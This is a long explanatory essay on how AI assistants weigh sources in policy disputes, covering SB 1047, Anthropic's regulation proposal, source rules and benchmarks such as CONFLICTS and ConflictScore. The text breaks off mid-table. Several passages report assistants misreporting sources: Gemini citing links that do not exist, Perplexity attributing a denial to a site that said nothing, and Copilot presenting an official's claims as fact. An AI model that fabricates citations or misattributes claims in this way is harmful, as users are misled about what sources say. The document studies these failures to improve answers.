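> I can't tell you reliably what's in the framework, because the White House hasn't published it. An official said on 3 August that it was complete. The June executive order describes a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other selected partners. People briefed on the framework told Axios yesterday that it covers only closed models. If the text comes out, you can check that point against it.

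In early December a user might ask whether AI companies need government approval to release a new model:

> The June 2026 executive order sets up voluntary testing and doesn't authorise licensing. The details are in a framework dated 31 July. The government was refusing to release it in early November, the date of the latest report I found, so I can't check what companies are asked to do. In practice, the government has influenced some launches. OpenAI said in June that it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models under export-control law until 30 June. Some critics say this amounts to licensing, while the administration describes the testing as voluntary. Publication of the framework, a new law or a court ruling could change this answer.

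## Investors' claims about AI bills

Outsiders couldn't check most claims about the testing framework because the White House kept it secret, but every version of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, was public. Investors still told startup founders that the bill could put them in prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so no court ever interpreted it.

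### What the investors said

Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches startups, organised an open letter against the bill in June. More than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter claimed that the bill's penalty for perjury meant AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

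The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a milder claim. In an interview with one of its own partners, the firm wrote that a developer could go to jail for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to a new state agency. This was much closer to the bill, because misrepresentation usually involves deceit, whereas people can fail to anticipate misuse through an honest mistake.

Other opponents made stronger claims. By 15 August, The Nation (2024) had reported warnings that the state could jail founders for "innocent paperwork mistakes". *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, quotes a claim that the agency could jail people for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

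### What the bill said about perjury

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as it stood on 3 July, required a developer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that it was following the bill's safety rules. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certificate. It had to describe the critical harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable" and assess the risk that the developer's safety plan wouldn't prevent them.

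Brookings explained that a person commits perjury in California by stating that something is true while knowing it is false. An executive who overlooked a danger would not have committed perjury, but one who certified that there was no danger after seeing tests reveal it might have. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill, put the maximum sentence at four years.

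Y Combinator's letter was circulating by 21 June, one day after legislators amended the bill, so the signatories had probably read the 5 June version. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) reproduced that version, with the proposed changes, in its analysis for a hearing on 18 June.

| Version | What a developer had to certify | Consequence of a false certificate |
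|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Compliance with the safety rules, and the basis for any exemption it claimed | Perjury for a lie; an honest mistake about an exemption was no violation if the developer reported it in time and stopped running the model |
| 20 June and 3 July | Compliance with the safety rules, yearly and soon after a model's release | Perjury for a lie; the exemption had gone, and the clause on honest mistakes with it |
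| After the amendments of 19 and 22 August | No certificate under penalty of perjury | Civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the state |

Y Combinator's claim was false under every version of the bill. The 5 June text expressly protected one kind of honest mistake. Legislators later deleted that protection, but perjury still required knowingly making a false statement.

An assistant can find the right document and still misread it. Legislatures often print amended bills with deleted words struck through. If a program extracts only the plain text, old and new wording run together, and the assistant may quote a deleted clause as part of the bill. For example, the perjury clause in the committee's copy contains the phrase "an annuala certification" when extracted as plain text.

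### The sponsor's mistakes

An executive who lied in a certificate could have gone to prison, so Wiener overstated his case when he first replied, in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), that "this is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison." He was more careful in his letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), where he wrote that "good faith mistakes are not perjury" and that criminal liability was limited to people who intentionally lie to the government.

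Wiener, the bill's sponsor, also misdescribed in the same letter when the state's attorney general could sue. He wrote that a suit was possible only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But the bill allowed civil penalties even for violations that had harmed nobody. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. His description became roughly right about seven weeks later, in August, when legislators limited such suits to cases where serious harm had occurred or was imminent. Until then, an assistant that relied on the sponsor's account would have been wrong about when the state could sue.

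### Andreessen Horowitz's second attempt

On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered Wiener in a letter that cited the bill section by section. The firm conceded that he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But it argued that executives would have to swear to vague matters, such as the magnitude of possible harms, and might face prosecution for omitting a dire outcome "regardless of likelihood".

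This was an exaggeration, because the certificate covered only harms that a model might "reasonably" cause, and an honest judgement that a danger is remote is not a lie. But the argument had a basis, because executives would have been signing predictions about a technology that nobody understands well, and a prosecutor could later have disputed what they knew. Brookings also reported a worry that an "ambitious prosecutor" might misuse the clause. The firm also predicted, plausibly, that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

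Some of the letter's other claims fail when checked against the 3 July text:

- The firm wrote that developers would have to certify risks before their products went on sale. The bill set the deadline for the first certificate at 30 days after release. The 5 June version had required some sworn statements before training, so the firm may have been arguing against an old text.
- The firm wrote that at least three existing models exceeded one of the bill's computing thresholds. That threshold was for fine-tuning, the further training of a model that the bill already covered. The firm had compared it with the computing power used to train those three models in the first place.
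- The firm wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell only on whoever first trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with an enormous amount of computing power.

The firm was right about cost, though. Wiener had written that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, but the 3 July text also covered heavily fine-tuned models and set no minimum cost for them. Brookings wrongly called the firm's statement a misreading, perhaps because it relied on the final bill, which set a minimum of $10 million for fine-tuning.

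By 23 August, opponents had acknowledged in a coalition letter, posted by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), that amendments had "touched on" the perjury penalty. They still opposed the bill, mainly over liability. Anyone who repeated the prison claim after that date was describing a clause that no longer existed. A later California bill on advanced AI addressed the worry behind the claim. Amendments to that bill's ban on false statements exempted those made reasonably and in good faith, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

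On 5 August 2024 a founder might have asked whether SB 1047 could send AI developers to prison. A good answer would have been:

> SB 1047 is still a bill, and it wouldn't make failing to foresee misuse a crime. The current version would make a senior executive certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company follows the bill's safety rules. Lying on the certificate could be a crime, but an honest mistake wouldn't be. The bill covers models that cost over $100 million to train, and some that developers make by heavily fine-tuning those models. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, argues that the certificate is vague enough to put honest executives at risk.

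### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In a current dispute, an AI company is asking for regulation and a government adviser is objecting. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible US law for companies that build the most advanced models. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, and pace the development of the most advanced models more generally.

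AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios column, adds that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. It also reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had accused Amodei of refusing to fix Fable, called the plan "regulatory capture".

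An assistant should check headlines about the plan against the essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also carried the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", but Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A day earlier, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) had reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, whereas VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also pleaded for strict limits. Both accounts can be true, because a company can want limits without endorsing Amodei's list.

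Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit, for example by adding costs that smaller rivals can't afford. Sacks's charge is therefore about both effects and motive. The effects would depend on which developers a law covered and how much compliance cost them. Amodei has published what he calls an "early outline", so there is no bill to check. In June, Anthropic proposed a more detailed framework under which developers would hire an independent evaluator and publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder. Those duties would favour big companies if they applied to small ones too.

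Anthropic has a large financial interest in the outcome. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A slowdown for everyone could preserve that lead. But Anthropic's new shareholders would lose money if the government blocked a release, so the company has financial reasons both to favor and to oppose a slowdown.

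Anthropic has also asked for weaker rules. In July 2024, it offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it (Anthropic, 2024). According to Brookings, the company requested the August amendment that barred the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices until serious harm was imminent.

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and he advises a president whose administration has been fighting Anthropic in court since March. An assistant should mention these interests alongside Anthropic's, though they don't determine whether his charge is correct.

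Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reported Sacks's argument that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. This can be checked, and Sacks is right, since no law forces a company to train a stronger model. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. Amodei (2026) had warned of this kind of "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sacks's argument therefore supports asking companies to do more voluntarily, but a common rule could still be useful.

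*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". Without evidence that people secretly coordinated it, an assistant can report Sacks's suggestion but has no reason to treat it as likely.

### What an investor's word is good for

Y Combinator's letter shows that the firm and its co-signers opposed SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz's letter is good evidence of the firm's stake, which the firm described as over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers. A user can learn from share prices how the market reacted to a bill, but explanations of why a price moved are often guesses.

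Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that even young AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. An investor could know this, but the firm's evidence was how much money startups had raised. Training bills would have been much better evidence, because a startup can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model.

For what a bill says, an assistant should cite the text, not an investor's reading of it.

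Unlike an investor commenting on a bill, a reporter at a business magazine usually has no stake in the companies in the story and has editors who can require a correction. Fortune (2024), for example, attributed the claim that the bill would "stifle open-source AI" to Andreessen Horowitz and the accusation of inaccuracy to Wiener. An assistant should treat that story as an ordinary secondary report.

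A page's format can make it look like journalism when it isn't. In Andreessen Horowitz's interview, for example, the firm questioned its own partner on its own site. Kalshi, whose post helped spread the false ChatGPT story, is a betting platform. An investor's opinion column is still investor commentary when a newspaper prints it.

### Is it unfair to discount a speaker's interest?

Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is ad hominem. Andreessen Horowitz's point about the missing minimum cost for fine-tuning was correct, regardless of the firm's $35 billion. When a speaker cites a clause that anyone can read, an assistant should read it and judge the argument against the text.

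A bare assertion is different because the listener has only the speaker's word for it. As an invented example, suppose the initial odds are 1 to 4 that a bill would jail developers for honest mistakes. A lawyer with no stake would make the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 6. An investor who opposes the bill would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, a ratio of only 1.5.

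| Who makes the claim | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer with no stake | 6 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| Investor who opposes the bill | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |

The investor's claim is some evidence, but weaker than the lawyer's. Once the assistant has read the clause and the law on perjury, neither claim should add much, because the assistant can check directly what the two people were describing.

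A speaker's interest in a bill is also a reason to look for what they left out. An opponent will tend to quote the bill's harshest clause and skip the definition that limits it, while a sponsor may do the reverse. Footnotes make omissions easier to check, but they don't make an argument correct. Andreessen Horowitz's mistaken comparison of computing thresholds, for example, had a footnote. Models may be swayed by this appearance of rigour.

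In early December 2026 a user might ask, "Is Anthropic's plan for AI regulation just regulatory capture?" An assistant could answer:

> It's too early to tell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline on 30 November, but I haven't found a bill based on it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls it regulatory capture. Anthropic is a leading AI company that has just gone public, and it could benefit if the rules were harder on smaller rivals, though they could also delay its own models. Sacks has interests here too. He is a venture capitalist, and the administration he advises is in court with Anthropic. If a bill appears, it would help to check which companies it covers and what compliance would cost them.

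If the assistant is Claude, it should add that Anthropic made it.

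## Rules for choosing sources and reporting disagreement

Several of the disputes covered so far became clearer once someone read the bill, letter or policy page that the reports described. AI developers' published rules give assistants little guidance on when to read these original documents. Broadcasters and Wikipedia's editors have written more detailed rules about sources, and Wikipedia's editors are wary of original documents.

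### What the published rules require

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the model's system prompt of 1 September, which gives June 2026 as the end of Claude's reliable knowledge. Under this prompt, when someone asks about current events, Claude should give its latest information, note that it "may be outdated" and suggest a web search. If Claude can't verify a figure, name or fact, it "says so when it states it". It should neither confirm nor deny events after June 2026 that it can't check.

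Anthropic has tightened these rules during 2026. Its April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in *System Prompts*, already told Claude to admit when it wasn't certain of something it recalled. But the prompt had no separate rule for figures and names, and it didn't tell Claude to say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

Two clauses in the September prompt affect policy questions, although Anthropic probably wrote them for other reasons. In the rules on users' mental health, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid "speculating on the motivations of anyone other than itself, unless specifically asked". If Claude applied this to officials, it would leave theories about motive out of an answer about what a department ordered, but could discuss them if the user asked why. In a rule on copyright, Anthropic forbids Claude to reproduce passages from "books and articles, in whole or in part". Read literally, this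 would stop Claude from quoting the decisive sentence of a news story, though it could still quote a law.

The prompt has no rule about using original documents or choosing between conflicting pages, perhaps because Anthropic keeps such rules elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published versions apply to "some chats with web search turned off", and the versions for chats with search on are not published. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about its instructions and got the answer that the guidelines on search and citation were in separate, unpublished blocks. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic's page supports the main point, which is that outsiders can't read the rules that matter most when search results disagree.

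Anthropic also has a constitution, a long document on the values it wants Claude to have. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the document relies on principles more than rigid rules, and that the company uses it in training, for example to rank responses. The constitution can therefore shape how Claude treats sources even when no instruction in the conversation mentions them.

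OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its core as a "Chain of Command", which determines whose instructions apply when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. The honesty rules matter more for handling conflicting news reports, because the Chain of Command doesn't determine which report is right. In a list of the February 2025 rules, thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* puts "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" at user level, but "Express uncertainty" only at guideline level. Guidelines were the weakest rules, which the context of a conversation could override. A company that wanted its chatbot to sound confident could therefore have stopped it from hedging more easily than it could have made it lie.

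Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025) wrote *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* for the BBC and the EBU, which had studied thousands of assistants' answers about the news. The toolkit describes 38 ways in which such answers can fail, and it treats an outdated fact and an outdated source as separate failures. For example, Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and accurately cited a 2023 story, but Sweden had joined since then. The toolkit also requires an assistant to attribute opinions clearly and to convey "the level of certainty that is warranted".

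Yezza and colleagues have no rule for preferring original sources. Their closest clause covers sources "linked to some of the actors or stakeholders involved", which would include a ministry's own order. An assistant may cite such a source but must make the link clear. The broadcasters also have an interest in these rules, because assistants use their journalism and several of the rules protect their reputations or make sure they get credit.

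Wikipedia's editors base articles mainly on secondary sources and allow a primary source only for plain facts that any educated reader could find in it without special knowledge. An editor may quote a statute but not interpret how it applies to a particular company. An organisation's website can support uncontroversial facts about the organisation, but not its claims about others. Because early reports often contain serious errors, editors are supposed to wait a day or two before adding details of a breaking story. Since 2018 they have kept a list rating outlets whose reliability they often debate, though a good rating doesn't make every article from an outlet usable.

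| | Claude's prompt, September 2026 | BBC and EBU toolkit, October 2025 | Wikipedia's policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | No rule | No preference, but disclose the source's links to the people involved | Only for plain facts that need no interpretation |
| Recency | Note that information may be outdated and suggest a search | Avoid outdated facts and outdated sources | Wait before relying on breaking news |
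| Attribution | Present the arguments for a position as the case others would make | Attribute opinions, and credit news agencies | Attribute disputed opinions, and cite the page you read |
| Uncertainty | Admit when a fact can't be verified | Match the tone to the evidence | Leave out what reliable sources don't support |

Wikipedia's caution suits an encyclopedia written by anonymous volunteers, whose legal knowledge nobody can check. It is harder to apply to an assistant, because an encyclopedia can wait two days, while a user who asks whether a product is still legal needs an answer that night.

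### Originals first or independent reports first

People who put original documents first argue that every rewrite can introduce an error. Yezza and colleagues give a small example. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said of Donald Trump's tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT then put the words "stupid trade war" in quotation marks, as if Trudeau had said them.

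The errors also accumulate. Suppose each rewrite of a story has a 90% chance of keeping the word "draft". After five rewrites, the chance that the word is still there is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An assistant that opens the original document avoids the errors introduced by these rewrites.

One reason to use independent reports is that people describe their own actions favourably. When a Canadian broadcaster asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it. Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one Russian embassy page to explain how long Vladimir Putin had been president, and left out that constitutional changes made in his favour had allowed him to rule for so long.

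An assistant can also misread a primary source. Gemini cited a White House page for the claim that Trump had put tariffs on "fentanyl-related items", but the page described the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop the fentanyl trade. Legal texts are even easier to misread because they can give ordinary words special definitions, like "foreign person" in the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

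Much of this disagreement depends on how accurately the assistant reads. Suppose it misreads one legal text in five, while a specialist reporter misdescribes one in ten. If the assistant had to choose between its own reading and the reporter's account, it should trust the reporter. An assistant that misread only one text in twenty should trust its own reading instead. These numbers are invented, and the true ones will vary with the model, the reporter and the text.

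Using both the document and the report is better than using either alone. If the errors in the first example are independent, the assistant and the reporter will both be wrong about 2% of texts, and exactly one of them will be wrong about 26%. When only one is wrong, their accounts will disagree, so the assistant will know to look again. The assistant loses this benefit if it reads the report first and then sees in the document whatever the reporter saw.

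### What was said, what it does and why

The original is nearly always a better source than a report for what somebody said or signed. Even an expert's report on a public letter is no more reliable about its wording than the letter itself. A report is the best source only when the original is secret, lost or in a language the assistant reads badly. In those cases, a report that quotes the document is better than one that paraphrases it.

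An assistant usually needs both the original text and reporting on it to establish what a measure does, because the original won't show that a court later suspended it. The original may also depend on other texts, as the Pentagon's letters about Anthropic did. Sometimes there is no original to read. According to Yezza and colleagues, Perplexity told a Czech broadcaster that surrogacy was banned, but Czech law neither permits nor forbids it. An assistant can't confirm that no law exists by opening one document, so it needs someone who knows the field.

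An order that came out an hour ago is a difficult case because no specialist has written about it yet. Wikipedia's editors would wait, but an assistant should quote the relevant clause, say what it appears to mean, and make clear that this is its own reading. If the assistant refused to interpret the clause, the user would be left with the headlines, whose writers may not have read it.

An original document gives only the stated reason for an action. Independent reporting is more useful for learning why somebody acted, especially if it rests on internal messages or sworn testimony. But outside writers don't have access to the actor's thoughts, so their theories may be only guesses. Assistants can make such guesses too. For example, Copilot implied, without offering evidence, that Elon Musk had left his post as an adviser to Trump because of the public reaction to an alleged Nazi salute.

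So neither side is right about every claim. An answer about one event may need the order for its wording, a lawyer for its legal effect, and a reporter for the arguments behind it. A single ranking of outlets can't account for this because it ranks each source the same for every claim.

### The CONFLICTS benchmark

Choosing good sources doesn't settle how to present a disagreement between them. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models adjust their answers to the kind of disagreement they find. The team, mostly at Google, took 458 queries from existing question sets and collected an average of about nine web pages for each. For most queries, they used Google's top ten results.

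The short extracts on a search results page were a poor basis for judging conflicts. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", they gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full pages showed that these were dates of different events in the company's history. The researchers therefore gave the models a longer passage from each page.

Two annotators independently sorted each query into one of five categories and then discussed any differences. A third expert reviewed the result. To tell compatible answers from conflicting ones, the annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all the pages.

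| Category | Queries | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
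| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefer the latest information, and mention older figures if useful |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong page and answer from reliable ones |

These categories fit the policy disputes fairly well. A page that still gives the 90-day limit from the May draft of Trump's testing order is outdated. The reports that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical advice were misinformation. Whether Anthropic's plan for regulation is self-serving is a matter of conflicting opinions, at least until there is a bill.

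But each query gets only one category, while a policy question often contains several. Someone who asked in mid-June whether the government had banned Claude Fable was asking about the model's availability, the scope of a letter and perhaps the officials' reasons. Reports agreed about the availability, differed about the scope, partly because of loose wording, and openly conflicted about the reasons. An assistant should therefore categorize each claim separately, because treating the whole question as a debate would cast doubt on the parts that everyone accepts.

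### How the models did in 2025

Models were poor at identifying the kind of conflict. Their accuracy ranged from 53.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Labelling every query "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

Cattan and colleagues also had the models write answers, and used another model to judge whether each answer behaved as expected. The judge agreed with people on 89 of 100 sampled answers. With an ordinary prompt, between 59% and 68% of the answers passed. When a query had one correct answer, the models included it about nine times out of ten, but they tended to present it badly. For example, one answer said that season 5 of *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017 and that "the season was released on May 30, 2017". The April date was correct, but the answer presented an incorrect date from another page as if both could be true.

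The researchers then tried three other prompts. In one, the model first named the kind of conflict and then wrote its answer in a second step. Another had it do both at once. In the third, the researchers gave the model the annotators' category, to find out how much a perfect classification would help. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning show the percentage of answers that behaved as expected, rounded to whole numbers:

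| Kind of query | Ordinary prompt | Classify first, then answer | Classify and answer at once | Correct category given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78 | 75 | 71 | 90 |
| Complementary information | 83 | 83 | 78 | 95 |
| Conflicting opinions | 36 | 73 | 70 | 88 |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74 | 76 | 79 | 80 |

Naming the conflict before answering made a large difference when the sources expressed conflicting opinions. Without that step, the model usually gave only one side or clearly favoured one. The step slightly harmed answers to queries with no conflict, probably because looking for disagreement makes a model more likely to report some. Unnecessary hedging was a common fault in the answers the researchers examined by hand.

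The last row is the most relevant to false and outdated reports. Classifying first gained about one query there, and classifying and answering at once gained about three. Giving the model the correct category helped less in this row than in any other, gaining only about four queries, probably because a model that knows some page is wrong or old still has to work out which one.

Newer models have replaced all the ones in this test, so the scores don't describe current models. The benchmark also can't measure how well any model resists a false report, because only five of its 458 queries involve misinformation, and the published results combine those five with the queries involving outdated information. Cattan and colleagues suggest that misinformation was rare because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. That protection is weaker for breaking news. In the ChatGPT case, ordinary news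 sites carried the false story, and some were still repeating it days after OpenAI denied it.

### ConflictScore and the weight of numbers

A more recent measure, *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), shows what can go wrong when a method treats all pages alike. It is meant to detect answers that hide disagreement among their sources. A model splits an answer into single claims and, for each claim, labels every page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Some earlier measures accept a claim if any page supports it, so an answer can get full marks even if half its sources contradict it.

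The method produces two numbers, and lower is better for both. The first is the share of claims that some pages support and others contradict. The second starts with a ratio for each claim,

contradicting pages ÷ (supporting pages + contradicting pages),

and averages it over all the claims. A page counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. An answer that states a rule together with its exceptions can therefore score well.

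With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly judged whether a claim had conflicting evidence in 93% of 2,293 test items. Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports on 100 contested subjects, with no instructions about conflict, brief advice to hedge, or detailed rules on hedging and attribution. The instructions barely helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of claims with conflicting evidence fell from 51.3% without instructions to 50.4% with the brief advice and 50.2% with the detailed rules. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%.

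The small gains may be partly due to how they were measured. A careful writer might report that one agency says a rule is in force and another says it isn't. If the method splits this sentence into two claims, each contradicts some of the pages, and the writer gets a lower score despite attributing both properly. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The small gains are therefore not good evidence that telling a model to attribute claims is useless.

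The method was more helpful as feedback. The researchers gave models questions with two possible answers, let them search, showed them any conflicts the method found in the evidence, and asked them to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a prompt that only encouraged it to pay attention to the evidence. Where the method had found conflicts, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

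In one case from the study, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it. After it was told about the conflict, it found several official-looking pages listing chewing as illegal and changed its answer to a wrong one.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives every page equal weight. Suppose an assistant finds ten news pages reporting that ChatGPT has stopped giving medical advice and one page with OpenAI's denial. One of the eleven pages contradicts the false claim that it has stopped, giving a ratio of 0.09, while ten contradict the true claim that it hasn't, giving a ratio of 0.91. The false claim therefore scores much better, even if all ten pages copied a single post. An answer that described both the reports and the denial could score better than either claim, but the user still wouldn't know which to believe.

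In a first attempt to give better sources more weight, the researchers had a model rate how trustworthy the pages were before it answered again. Its accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, which is too little to mean much. General trustworthiness may be the wrong thing to rate, since a reputable newspaper can repeat a false story. Identifying which pages share an origin and which writers had seen the document would probably help more.

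### Citing what was read

An assistant should cite the page on which it read a claim. Wikipedia gives its editors the same advice. A model that has read only a news story about a court ruling may cite the ruling itself because a court looks more authoritative. If the reporter misdescribed the ruling, the user will then blame the court for the error or waste time looking for a sentence that isn't there.

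The answer should also name the original source that a page relies on. Yezza and colleagues report that Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" when it cited articles that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies. This denies the agency credit and makes one agency story look like independent reports when several outlets carry it. When the answer reports an opinion, it should name the person who holds it. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the Los Angeles fires, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

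If the assistant hasn't seen the original, it should say so. Before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic became public, an assistant that had found the Reuters story could have written:

> Reuters, which has seen the letter, reports that officials feared foreign military intelligence users could get hold of the models. I read the Reuters story on the website of the newspaper Dawn. I haven't seen the letter itself.

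The user can tell from this who read the letter, where the assistant found the account and what remains unchecked. In a short answer, the assistant could convey most of this by writing "according to Reuters, which saw the letter" and linking to Dawn. That would also fit Anthropic's rule that Claude should keep caveats brief.

An assistant should link to any source it names. Gemini repeatedly attributed statements about the fires to the Canadian broadcaster CBC News, but none of its five links led there, and CBC staff couldn't find the statements outside interviews with experts. An assistant also shouldn't guess at a link's address. Gemini produced links to articles from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that didn't exist, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted them.

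Putting one link directly after each important claim is more useful than adding more links, which doesn't make an answer easier to check. For example, when asked how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, Perplexity listed 19 links and used three of them. A sentence that combines a date from an order with a criticism from a law firm needs two links, each next to the part it supports.

Yezza and colleagues count paywalled and foreign-language pages as poor sources because the user can't easily check them. An assistant that follows this rule too strictly might cite a free rewrite instead of the story it relied on. It should cite the story it used, mention the paywall, and add a free page only after confirming that it contains the same claim.

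A page that doesn't mention a claim also can't support a denial of it. When Perplexity found nothing about Musk's alleged salute on the Georgian broadcaster's site 1tv.ge, it wrote that "according to 1tv.ge" he hadn't made one. The site hadn't said that, and Perplexity could have just reported that it found no coverage there.

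## Experiments on which sources models believe

Rules about sources are useful only if a model's answers respond to the right features of the pages it reads. Two controlled experiments tested this with invented facts, so that the models couldn't use their training to settle a disagreement. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) varied who made a claim and how often it appeared. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) varied the statistics that a source gave to support a claim.

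### How a source's name changes an answer

Schuster and colleagues made 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about 373 invented people, organisations, buildings and other entities by altering one fact at a time. In one pair, the tables differ only in the birth date of a woman called Sarah Kim, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. Thirteen open-weight models had to say which version was right by answering A or B. Without any sources, the models picked the original and altered facts about equally often, so neither version was more plausible.

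The researchers then put an invented source above each table. It could be a government agency such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. They measured a model's source preference (SP) for each pair as

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources),

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A, rescaled so that A and B add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date 50% when neither table has a source, and 70% when the registry vouches for 1986 and a social media user for 1987. Its preference for the registry is then 20 percentage points. The subtraction removes any leaning towards the date itself. Many models also favoured a table because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

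A "preference" here means only a shift in probability. All thirteen models shifted towards a table with a source and away from one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last, whether they were named people or social media users. Eleven of the thirteen ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations. This effect vanished when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just responding to a large number.

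This ranking is a sensible default for a date of birth, which a civil registry is in a good position to know. It helps less in a policy dispute. Defense Secretary Hegseth's post about Anthropic and the narrower letter he signed days later both came from the government, so preferring government sources doesn't help a model choose between them. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the ranking, and point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that an individual sometimes knows better.

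Asking a model which sources it trusts doesn't reliably show what its answers depend on. When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models mostly stated the same preferences their answers had shown, but more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, the stated preference was the reverse.

The tables couldn't establish Sarah Kim's date of birth, so the best answer was that the sources disagreed. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the thirteen models gave it an average probability below 4%, with or without sources. Only two models ever gave it more than half: Qwen2.5 32B when the tables had no sources (59.4%) and Qwen2.5 14B when they did (55.9%). The models still had to pick from a list and couldn't explain their choice, so the experiment can't show how often an assistant writing in its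 own words would report both dates.

### Repetition can reverse the ranking

The researchers tested how firm the ranking was by setting one table from a government agency against a claim from social media. They gave the social media side extra support in three ways and measured how far the average preference moved.

| Extra support for the social media claim | Average change, in points | Side the models favoured afterwards |
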